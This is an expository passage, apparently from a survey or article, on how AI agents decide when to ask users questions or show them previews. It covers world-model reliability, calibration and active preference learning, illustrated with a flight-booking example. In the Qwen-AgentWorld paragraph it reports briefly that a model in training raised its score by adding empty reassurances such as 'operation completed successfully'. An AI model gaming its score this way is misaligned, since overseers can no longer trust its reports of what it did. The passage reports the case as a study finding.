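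Patel and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions, using a method called Reflection-DPO. A teacher model is given the user's preferences and chooses actions that fit them. A student model, which is not given the preferences, is trained either to take the teacher's action or to ask a question that would help it predict that action. ReAct, in the table below, is a standard method in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action.

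| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with example users | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

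REVOIR did best when its prompt included the preference profiles of familiar users, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as the trained model. For familiar users, those profiles included that of the person it was serving, so the 56% for new users is the fairer figure. The agent stopped after about two questions because it estimated that a third would bring little benefit, not because of the penalty for asking, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set close to zero.

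Without example users, the results depended on how the agent represented its beliefs as well as on the decision rule. The agent satisfied about half of the preferences when it tracked the probability of each one separately, but only 33 to 36% when it tracked whole sets of preferences, which was no better than ReAct. Even a model that knew every preference satisfied only 65.5%, so some of the shortfall has nothing to do with asking.

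To score an action in this kitchen, REVOIR writes a complete plan and predicts the final state. This produces much of what a preview would need, but REVOIR only asks the user questions and doesn't show them the plan or prediction. The third step could in principle use the same method to estimate the value of showing two predicted breakfasts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test this, so their results support the rule for deciding when to query but don't show whether previews would have worked better than questions.

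### When corrections are cheap

An agent can also learn by acting and letting the user correct the result. Suppose the airline allows free changes for a day, the user notices any wrong booking, and having to correct it reduces the value of the result by 5. In the worked example, the agent could book path A immediately. The price-minded users would keep it and the others would switch to B, so the expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 75, or 92.5. Showing the preview first, and still allowing corrections afterwards, lowers the expected value to 88.5, so the preview is not worthwhile in this case.

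This depends on users noticing the mistake while they can still undo it. If only half noticed in time, booking first would yield about 81 and previewing first about 86. If the fare were non-refundable, the original calculation would apply.

REVOIR makes the same comparison but adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. With the most generous allowance for long messages, the agent asked an average of 5.6 clarifying questions when its first answer was final. When a simulated user could correct it, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about equally good. With the tightest allowance, questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the total number of interruptions to 2.2.

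Real users may be less helpful than simulated ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read logged conversations and judge whether the answers would have satisfied them. Of the 18 answers the simulated user rejected, people would have accepted 10, mostly because a wrong answer looked right. An agent that relies on corrections will miss these mistakes. Showing alternatives beside the finished result might help people spot them.

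Sometimes an agent can avoid the choice by covering every interpretation. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before replying, its direct answers beat every method that asked questions. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The study's scoring did not penalise the extra length, and a user who wanted one name might find the list tiresome. This approach also doesn't work for actions such as booking flights, because the agent can't book every option and let the traveller choose later.

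### Preferences the user does not have yet

The argument that a query cannot make a decision worse depends on the query only revealing what was already true of the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that a question leaves the value of each action unchanged, but a preview can change it. For example, a traveller may start to care about luggage only after seeing a fare that includes it.

One way to keep the rule is to let θ include what the user would want if they saw the relevant fact. Some travellers would want the luggage allowance if they saw it, and others would not. Both groups would give the same answer to an open question, so its value of information is zero. A preview that includes the allowance can distinguish the groups, provided their responses do not depend too much on how the agent displays it.

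The benchmark *ACCORD* tests whether agents bring such facts up. It has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. The shopping scenarios take place in a simulated shop with over a million products, and each travel scenario requires two to four bookings, with about 14 options for each booking. A shopping scenario contains about five preferences on average, and a travel scenario about 11.

The simulated user reveals each kind of preference under different conditions. It states a withheld preference when the agent asks directly. It says it is flexible only after the agent reports difficulty, and it offers a fallback for an unachievable preference only after learning that its first choice is unavailable. It reveals a triggered preference only if the agent mentions the specific feature, such as the carbon-fibre plate in a running shoe, and it deflects general questions.

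The scores below are for agents using ReAct. A score of 1 means the agent fully satisfied every preference of that kind in the sessions it completed.

| Task and model | Withheld | Flexible | Unachievable | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Shopping: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Shopping: GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
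| Shopping: GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Shopping: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Travel: Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Travel: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Travel: GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Travel: GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Travel: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

In the shopping task, every model did far worse on triggered preferences than on any other kind. In the travel task, models scored about as low on unachievable preferences as on triggered ones, and DeepSeek and Claude scored lower on unachievable ones. The travel scores therefore don't support the paper's statement that triggered preferences are the hardest in both tasks.

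The design of the travel task may explain the difference. One option in each category satisfies everything the user wants, so an agent that finds it by asking about other preferences satisfies the triggered one by luck. For unachievable preferences, a decoy that meets every requirement except the fallback prevents this. The flexible scores are also inflated, because the agent gets partial credit even when it fails to satisfy the preference.

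The agents rarely gave the simulated shoppers much chance to discover anything. Claude sent about two messages per shopping session, and DeepSeek sent none in at least half of its sessions. A second prompt made the agent state before each step whether it was uncertain about the user's preferences, but this brought no consistent improvement. Llama asked so many questions in the travel task that its completion rate fell from 96% to 23%.

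In *ACCORD*, asking a question that names a feature reveals a triggered preference just as well as showing a product that has the feature, so these results do not establish that agents need previews.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark with 130 incomplete requests for phone tasks, found a similar problem in seven frontier agents. The agents were much better at carrying out actions than at fitting them to the user, especially when they could learn a preference only by asking. They struggled most to recognise what only the user could tell them, and encouraging them to ask made them ask too much. These results concern withheld preferences and provide little evidence about triggered ones.

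### Training an assistant to offer options

Training might teach a model when to ask and when to show a preview, if prompting does not. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with simulated users who begin with only a rough idea of what they want. In one example, a user asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what tone that is. The user finds an emotional draft too much and a restrained one too distant, and after several attempts realises that they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

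The researchers represent what the user might come to want as a tree, with general intents at the top and specific ones below. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then "includes a cat". To build the trees, a language model lists the specific features of an existing story, article or drawing, makes them gradually more general, and arranges them in branches. This gives about 27 intents per work.

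The simulated user starts out aware of only a few general intents. They can discover a more specific one only after discovering its parent, and they can't ask for anything they haven't discovered. If the assistant asks about the next intent or produces something that satisfies it, the user discovers it at once. A near miss also helps a little, and enough of them reveal the intent. For example, a user who would like a story about a cat may get closer to realising this after seeing one about a dog.

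The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered intent and loses up to one point for a long response. Kim and colleagues used these rewards to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They compared the trained models with the untrained models, with the same models prompted to help users discover what they wanted, and with CollabLLM, an earlier assistant trained to ask follow-up and clarifying questions.

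Clarifying questions worked poorly. When Llama was prompted to help with discovery, it mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its discovery score in the drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. CollabLLM had the same problem. When prompted, Qwen offered concrete options instead, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

The simulator makes this outcome likely because its users cannot answer an open question about an intent they have not discovered. The experiment therefore shows how poorly an assistant performs if it keeps asking such users open questions, but not how often real people are in that position.

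Training produced moderate gains over the best alternative. The best trained version of Qwen raised the discovery score from 39.0% to 45.2% in creative writing and from 41.3% to 48.2% in technical writing. For Llama, the score rose from 38.2% to 42.4% in creative writing but did not improve in technical writing. In most cases the trained models also wrote less. They kept their advantage when the researchers replaced the language model behind the simulated user or changed the user's rules, but all these users were still programs built on the same idea of discovery.

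Alternating between offering options and developing one of them worked better than offering options at every turn. A version of Qwen that had only imitated good conversations produced nothing but questions or sets of options in 43% of its three-turn sequences. It discovered fewer intents than the versions with further training, which alternated. Users sometimes need to see a chosen draft developed before they can form a more specific preference about it. Under the rule, a query can therefore become valuable at the second draft even if it was worthless at the first.

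Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants, all based on Qwen. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If each group had 25 people, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. However, the trained assistant earned higher ratings early in the conversation, and its users took no longer to finish.

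Some participants felt the system had anticipated what they wanted. Others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised, and one complained that it removed an idea they had asked it to adjust. The training reward could not penalise steering, because the simulated user was already disposed to accept every intent in the tree.

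## Producing futures that can be trusted

A wrong prediction can make a preview worse than no preview. If the preview gives path A a 30% risk of delay when the real risk is 5%, the traveller spends $50 to avoid a small risk, and the agent records a choice they would not have made with the right figure. How much a simulated trajectory can be trusted depends largely on where its predictions come from.

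### Sources of a simulated future

| Source | What it gets right | What it costs | Tasks that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the actions in a copy of the environment | Nearly everything inside the copy | Building and resetting the copy, and running every branch | Code, files, desktop software, games |
| A dry run offered by the tool | The direct effects of one command | Almost nothing | Any tool with this feature |
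| Historical data or a domain simulator | How often things happen, or what follows from known rules | Collecting records, or writing and checking the rules | Repeated events such as flights; systems with clear rules, such as stock control |
| A trained world model | Patterns it met in training | Thousands of recorded interactions, often many more | Environments that someone has recorded |
| A language model asked what would happen | General expectations, and possibilities worth checking | One or a few calls to the model | Anything the agent can describe |

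In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used copies to test agents that operate desktop software. They saved the state of a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) before trying each candidate action and restored it afterwards. The futures they obtained differed from the live result in under 1% of the states they compared, mostly because a web page's colours or advertisements had changed.

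An agent can copy a codebase in this way, but not an airline. Copies are also least reliable where they depend on outside systems. To test the shop owner's payment module, the agent would need a stand-in for the payment provider. If the stand-in never completes a charge after a timeout, the test will not reveal the double charge.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. The file-copying program rsync can list the files it would copy or delete, and Terraform, which sets up cloud servers, can list the changes it would make. The prediction comes from the program that will do the work, but it covers only that program's own actions. It would not show that a colleague still needs one of the files.

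The obvious way to estimate the risk of a flight delay is to use records of past flights. If 30 of the last 100 flights were late enough for a passenger to miss the connection, the risk is probably between 21% and 39%. If the record covers only ten flights and three were that late, the risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Records are a poor guide to actions nobody has tried, or to delays at an airport that has just closed a runway.

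When the rules are known, a language model can write the simulator as a program. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accepted such a program only if it ran and never broke certain declared conditions. In three small test worlds, the accepted programs predicted all 24 twenty-step sequences exactly, while a language model predicting one step at a time got none right. But a program can pass these checks even if its rules are wrong. Every program written by a weak model passed, and none was right in every case. Schwoebel and several co-authors work for the company that publishes the framework, and they chose worlds whose rules can be written down completely.

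The agent booking the trip would combine these sources. It can look up the fares and timetable, estimate the risk of delay from past flights, and ask a language model what else a missed connection might disrupt.

### From a decision point to a set of futures

At the choice of connection, the agent could proceed as follows:

1. *Branch.* The agent lists the actions it could reasonably take. The computer-use agent that Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *R-WoM* proposes several actions only when it is unsure of its next move, and drops any that amount to the same thing. Dropping duplicates suits previews too. The other rule doesn't, because an agent that assumes everyone wants the lowest fare will feel no doubt about path A. It should also branch wherever another user might reasonably want something else.
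2. *Roll forward.* Starting from the same state, it follows each branch until the consequences the user might care about have appeared. Where chance plays a part, it follows more than one continuation. Path A needs one in which the traveller makes the connection and one in which they miss it.
3. *Record the consequences.* It notes the same features for every branch, such as price and arrival time, and where each value came from. A fare from the airline's website and a fare that a language model guessed should not look alike.
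4. *Attach uncertainty.* It gives a range or a probability for each prediction, and separates chance from ignorance. A flight can be late even if the model is perfect, and more simulation will not remove that risk. If the agent doesn't know whether the airline transfers bags, it can find out.
5. *Discard impossible branches.* It checks each branch against live data and known rules, and removes sold-out flights and connections shorter than the airport's minimum. It should not remove a branch merely because it conflicts with a preference the agent has guessed, since the user may correct that guess on seeing it.

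This usually leaves more futures than anyone would want to compare, and choosing which to show is a separate problem.

Current models may not follow these steps unless the software around them enforces it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in a clone of their environment before acting. Some agents used this option less than 1% of the time. Agents also misused about 15% of the predictions, for instance by simulating a single fixed future without considering alternatives.

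### How errors grow with depth

If each predicted step is right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, then all *n* steps are right with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

By this arithmetic, early language models seemed too unreliable to use as simulators. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the changes in a set of text games. At that rate, it would have less than a 1% chance of predicting ten in a row.

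Errors are independent if an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. This fails when errors have a common cause. For example, if the agent wrongly believes that an airline transfers bags between its flights, and relies on this belief at every stop, its mistakes will come in clusters. In the extreme case, a ten-step trajectory with 95% accuracy per step would be entirely right 95% of the time and entirely wrong the other 5%. But later steps are often harder to predict than early ones, and then an estimate based on the accuracy of the first step is too high.

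An early mistake can also spoil later predictions. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated subscription business by adding a false loss of $5,000 a week to the company's description. One model fed each predicted state into its next prediction, and the false loss lowered its score by 8 to 14 points out of 100 at every depth from one step to ten. Another model, which they had trained to write out all the changes in a single pass, scored 1.7 points lower on average. A false detail unrelated to the scored quantities barely lowered either model's score.

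Some predictions are only slightly wrong, such as an arrival time that is five minutes out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how such errors build up when a model is run forward. If each step adds an error of at most ε and can multiply the existing error by at most L, the total after H steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

Let ε be five minutes and H be ten steps. If delays carry over unchanged (L = 1), the prediction is off by at most 50 minutes. If slack in the timetable halves the existing error at each step (L = 0.5), the total error stays below ten minutes. With L = 1.5, it could exceed nine hours. A tight connection is worse than any of these cases, because a five-minute error can change whether the traveller catches the second flight.

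### Measured reliability of language models

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as world models in five text environments. They prompted some models with three examples and fine-tuned others (trained them further) on recorded interactions. The table shows how often the best prompted model and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model predicted the next state exactly.

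| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 99% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 71% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (replies from software tools) | 0% | 49% | not tested |

For the last column, agents worked through tasks inside the fine-tuned world model, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The replay ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when they acted directly in the real environment. In WebShop, the replays succeeded 20% of the time on average, compared with 30% for acting directly, because the model could not predict what a search would return. When the simulation began with real search results, the ratio for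 one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Starting a simulation with real data can therefore matter more than having a better model.

Mei and colleagues found a similar benefit from reference material. Given a computer screen and an action, three models picked the correct next screen from two candidates 77% to 86% of the time. When the models wrote out a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their answers matched the reference answers, but 85% to 95% matched when the models had relevant tutorials to read.

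The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers newer models and seven kinds of environment, including web search, phones and desktop software. A language model compared each predicted response with the real one and scored it out of 100. The team's own specially trained model averaged 58.7, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.6. These scores are not percentages of correct predictions, and stronger models have come out since. Of the five qualities scored, factual accuracy was the weakest, while format and consistency were the strongest. This is a problem for previews, because users can tell whether a prediction is coherent but often can't tell whether it is true. During training, one model learned to raise its score by adding reassurances such as "operation completed successfully", and the team had to introduce checks to discourage this.

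A model can also predict well on average and still be useless for comparing one path with another. Wang and colleagues took the same simulated company down three paths, including aggressive growth and cost cutting, and asked each model to predict the outcome of one path from the actions taken on it. Of the four models they compared, only their own did better than a forecast that ignored which path the company had taken, and two did worse. A world model used for previews therefore needs this kind of test as well as a measure of its accuracy.

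An agent can misread even an accurate future. When Nguyen and colleagues gave one agent a tutorial, it completed 57.4% of its desktop tasks. Adding real screenshots of what each action would lead to raised this to 58.0% at best, mainly because the agent often failed to recognise progress or success in them. The agents were choosing their own actions, so the study doesn't show whether a person would have learned anything from the same futures. It does suggest that an agent could simulate a trip correctly and then summarise it wrongly. Ordinary code can extract prices and times from the simulation more safely than a language model can.

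### How deep and how detailed

The agent can look further ahead and stay more accurate if it has fewer steps to predict. If six of the ten steps in a trip come from confirmed bookings and timetables, it has to predict only four. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance that the whole preview is right rises from 60% to 81%.

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), models also accumulate less error when they make coarse predictions over long periods, because they need fewer steps. "You would reach the hotel after midnight" is more likely to be right than a prediction of how long each taxi queue will take, and it is probably what the traveller needs to know.

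Extra detail can also be wasted. In *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), agents benefited more from knowing that a menu had opened than from an exact picture of it. Generated images also lose accuracy quickly. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) tested eight visual models over nine rounds of actions, and most scored below 75% for consistency after the fifth or sixth round.

The agent should keep any detail that could change the user's choice, and stop predicting once the paths are too uncertain to tell apart. If path B would get the traveller to dinner between six and nine, and path D between half past six and nine, the preview should not present B as the earlier option.

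### Calibrating a stated risk

An agent's stated risks are calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Suppose a delay would cost the traveller $200. At a 30% risk, path A has an expected loss of $60, so paying $50 for path B makes sense. But if the true risk is 10%, the expected loss is $20, and the traveller has paid $30 too much.

The agent can still learn something from this mistaken purchase. If the traveller believed the 30% figure, choosing B implies that a delay is at least as bad for them as losing $167. If they distrusted it and assumed 10%, the same choice implies at least $500. The agent therefore needs to know the risk the traveller assumed as well as the true risk.

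To check calibration, a provider can group past predictions by the risk the agent stated and count how many of the predicted events happened in each group. An agent that gave every flight the average rate of delay would pass this test without helping the traveller choose a flight, so the provider should also check that flights with higher stated risks were late more often.

Without such a record, a percentage from a language model is only a guess. The agent can compare predictions from several models and treat disagreement as a warning, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites cases in which models' estimates of their own uncertainty were poor enough to impair planning. Claims of no risk need particular care, because even if none of the last 100 travellers on path B had missed a connection, the true risk could be as high as about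 3%.

### Preferences about futures that cannot happen

Suppose the previews include a nonstop flight that costs $20 more than path A, but a language model invented the flight from an old timetable. The traveller picks it at once and explains that they hate changing planes, so the agent has learned a preference by offering an option that doesn't exist.

An agent that searches for attractive futures is especially likely to choose one that contains an error, because a model's mistakes can make an option look better than it is. If each of 20 candidate trips has an independent 5% chance of containing an invented advantage, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, and that trip will tend to rank near the top. The warning signs are an advantage with no source, a value that changes when the agent repeats the simulation, and an option that the agent can't find when it tries to book.

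Before showing a preview, the agent should confirm whatever makes each option stand out. If it discovers a mistake afterwards, it should tell the user what was false and offer the choice again with real options. The traveller may well dislike changing planes, so the agent can keep that as something to ask about. But it should not infer how much they would pay for a nonstop flight, and the false $20 figure may affect how they judge the real price.

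An invented drawback is harder to catch. If the agent wrongly predicts that path D's airport has no late bus, the traveller rejects path D and nobody discovers the mistake. The agent should also check the fact behind a rejection, particularly when the user gives it as their reason.

### When execution departs from the preview

A correct preview can go out of date if the fare rises or the last seat sells between the traveller's approval and the payment. The prediction may also have been wrong from the start, or the agent may take an action that the preview did not include. The agent must keep the approved preview and compare it with each real result as it comes in to notice these problems.

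The most important comparison comes just before a step that the agent can't undo. Terraform, for example, won't carry out a saved plan if its record of the servers has changed since the user saved the plan. A booking agent can likewise fetch the price, seats and conditions again before it pays.

An agent can repeat the simulation for consequences it cannot look up. In WebShop, where buying the wrong product ends the task, Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout and buy only if the world model predicted success. With up to ten checks per task, the success rate rose from 29% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 61% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though more checks did not always help.

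Not every surprise is a departure. If the preview gave a 30% risk of delay and the flight is late, the traveller had accepted that possibility, though the agent may need to ask how to rebook. Under the value-of-information rule, the agent should return to the user when:

- a price, time or risk has moved outside what the preview showed, and the change could alter their choice;
- it can no longer confirm a fact on which an irreversible step depends;
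- it needs to take an action that was not in the preview and that would spend money, share personal information or affect someone else;
- a constraint that the user has stated is now in danger;
- a new option or problem has appeared that might prompt a preference they have not yet formed.

Suppose path B now costs $65 more than path A, up from $50. At a 30% risk of delay, paying the extra $65 makes sense only if a delay is at least as bad for the traveller as losing $217. The traveller's earlier choice showed only that a delay is at least as bad as losing $167, so the agent should ask. If the price difference had fallen to $40, the agent could choose path B without asking.

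If path A's risk had risen to 40% when the price of B rose, the threshold would be about $163, and by this calculation the traveller would still prefer B. The agent should probably ask anyway, since such dollar figures are unstable and the traveller approved a lower price. It can avoid some of these interruptions by asking for a limit when the traveller approves, such as "book it if the difference stays under $70".

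## Choosing previews when the relevant features are known

An agent that has simulated twenty trips can't expect the traveller to read about all of them. If it already knows which features matter, such as price, risk of delay and choice of airport, it only has to learn how much each one matters to the traveller. Robotics researchers have studied the same problem for robot movements. The robot shows a person two or more trajectories, the person picks the best, and the robot uses the answer to decide what to show next.

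In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) tested this approach on autonomous driving. They point out that people often can't demonstrate the movement they want or put a number on how good a movement is, but picking the better of two is easier.

### From a choice to a set of weights

These methods usually treat the utility of a trajectory τ as a weighted sum of its features:

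U(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + …

Here φ₁(τ) is the value of the first feature, such as the price, and w₁ is how much the user cares about it. If price and delay risk are the only features, and a delay is as bad for the traveller as losing *c* dollars, a flight's utility in dollars is −price − *c* × risk.

A weighted sum suits latent preferences but not latent constraints, because enough of one feature can always make up for a lack of another. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) therefore handles the two separately. Its household robot treats known requirements as goals that every plan must meet, and learns only the preferences that a user would give up if necessary.

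People also make mistakes, or choose almost at random when two options are about equally good. The logistic choice model allows for this:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

The number β measures how closely the user's choices follow their utilities. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and at a very high β the user always picks the better option. With more than two options, the chance of picking each one is proportional to exp(βU), where U is that option's utility.

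Suppose the agent thinks a delay is equally likely to cost the traveller $100 or $300, and β is 0.05 per dollar. Path B costs $50 more than path A and removes a 30% risk, so its advantage is 0.30*c* − 50. That comes to −$20 for the first kind of traveller and +$40 for the second. By the formula, the first kind picks path B 27% of the time and the second kind 88% of the time. If the traveller picks B, Bayes' rule gives

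P(*c* = 300 | picks B) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 77%

If they pick path A instead, the probability falls to 14%. The earlier calculation assumed that the traveller made no mistakes, so choosing B meant that a delay was at least as bad as losing $167. If the traveller can make mistakes, choosing B makes a lower figure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

If the traveller then pays $30 to avoid a 20% risk on another leg, the probability rises to 88%. But this assumes that the traveller's errors in the two choices are independent, which is false if they repeat their first answer to be consistent.

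The model also assumes that a third option doesn't affect the relative chances of picking the first two. Decoys and near-duplicates violate this assumption. If a traveller is equally likely to pick flight A or B, adding a flight almost identical to B reduces A's predicted chance of being picked from a half to a third, although most people would presumably treat the two similar flights as one option. This is another reason to drop duplicates.

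### Choosing the next comparison

Sadigh and colleagues choose the comparison that should rule out as many candidate weights as possible, a method called *volume removal*. When the user gives a response q, the agent multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would give that response. Before the agent rescales the probabilities, their total has fallen from 1 to P(q), so the response has removed 1 − P(q). The average over the possible responses is

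volume removed = Σ P(q) × [1 − P(q)]

The volume removal score is highest when the agent expects every response to be equally likely, but responses are also equally likely when the user can't tell the options apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. Cutting the range in half means asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, and nobody could see the difference. The paper also proves that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. Volume removal works in practice because the algorithms that search for a good comparison usually settle on a different one.

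They propose to maximise *information gain*:

information gain = H(q) − Σ P(w) H(q | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the user will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the user's weights, averaged over the possible weights. Subtracting the second term penalises comparisons that the user would find hard.

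The two methods rank the flight comparisons very differently. The table uses the same two kinds of traveller as before.

| First option or second option | Picks second if a delay costs $100 | Picks second if a delay costs $300 | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical flights | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Path A, or path B ($50 more, avoids a 30% risk) | 27% | 88% | 0.489 | 0.30 bits |
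| A riskier flight, or one that costs $100 more and avoids a 60% risk | 12% | 98% | 0.495 | 0.66 bits |
| Path B, or path C ($40 more, equally safe) | 12% | 12% | 0.210 | 0 bits |

The identical flights are the best comparison to show according to volume removal. Both they and the choice between B and C are worthless under information gain, since the choice between B and C is easy but gets the same answer from everyone. The third comparison is the most informative because each kind of traveller would find it easy, but different kinds would choose differently.

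Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly chosen sets of weights for each task, and information gain learned the weights faster in all four. They then had 15 people compare simulated drives and throws, and 12 people compare the movements of a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method for each task, in random order and without knowing which method produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the driving and throwing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

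The participants ranked the features before they began, to encourage consistent answers. People who are still working out what they want would probably fit the model less well. An "about equal" button may help them, since it reduced wrong answers in the simulations. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which also uses demonstrations, reports that information gain reduced wrong answers most in the early questions, when the robot had the least information.

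Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a cost from the information gain of each comparison and stop when no comparison is worth its cost. They prove that looking one comparison ahead is enough for this rule, because earlier answers can only reduce the information expected from later ones. However, earlier answers can increase how much later ones improve a decision. In the earlier train example, learning either condition alone was worthless, but learning both was valuable. Information gain would give the agent a reason to ask about each condition, but also about things that have no bearing on the trip.

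### Informative previews that change nothing

Suppose the agent considers three equally likely profiles, scores how well each path suits each profile, and expects the user to always pick the better option.

| Profile | Path A | Path B | Path D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about price | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Must be on time | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Wants the other airport | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The agent's uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If it shows paths A and B, only the price-minded traveller picks A. This happens one time in three and identifies the profile. Otherwise two profiles remain, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The expected gain is 1.585 − ⅔ × 1, or 0.918 bits. Showing all three paths separates all three profiles and gains the full 1.585 bits. Showing B next to the overpriced path C gains nothing, because everyone picks B.

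Now suppose path D has sold out. If the agent books at once, it should choose path B, which has an expected value of 70. It could still ask the traveller to compare B with D, and the answer would yield 0.918 bits of information. If they pick D, they want the other airport, and B suits them better of the two flights left. If they pick B, they care about either price or punctuality, and B is again the better booking on average. The agent learns something about the traveller but books B either way.

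Comparing A with B also yields 0.918 bits, but this time a traveller who picks A gets path A, which raises the expected value from 70 to 83.3. Information gain scores the two comparisons equally, whereas the value-of-information rule distinguishes them. The traveller's taste in airports may still be worth knowing if the agent will book more trips for them, but then the calculation should include those trips.

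### The best options to show are also the best to ask about

Calculating the value of information for every possible set of previews takes a lot of computing. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) shows that, under certain conditions, the agent can instead look for the set with the highest value as a recommendation, because that set also has the highest value as a question. A set's value as a recommendation is what the user can expect to get by taking their favourite from it. Its value as a question is what they can expect if the agent hears their choice and then picks the best of all available options.

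With path D available again, the values are as follows:

| Previews shown | Information gain | Value as a recommendation | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0 bits | 70 | 70 |
| A and B | 0.918 bits | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| A and D | 0.918 bits | 80 | 83.3 |
| B and D | 0.918 bits | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| A, B and D | 1.585 bits | 100 | 100 |

B and D is the best pair by either measure. The pair A and D is worth more as a question than as a recommendation, because a traveller who picks D over A may need B, which the agent can then offer.

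When users make no mistakes, no question can beat the best set of recommendations, and the proof is short. For any question, each possible answer would lead the agent to recommend some option. If the user sees all of those options instead of the question, they can pick the one that suits them best, so on average they do at least as well as they would if the agent chose for them. That set of recommendations is therefore worth at least as much as the question.

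The agent can use the same step to search quickly for good previews. It starts with any set, replaces each option with the one it would recommend if the user picked it, and repeats until the set stops changing. In Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, this method took 0.05 seconds on 506 products, while calculating the value of every question took two weeks. But the search can stop before it finds the best set, as in the trip example, where it turns A and D into A and B and goes no further.

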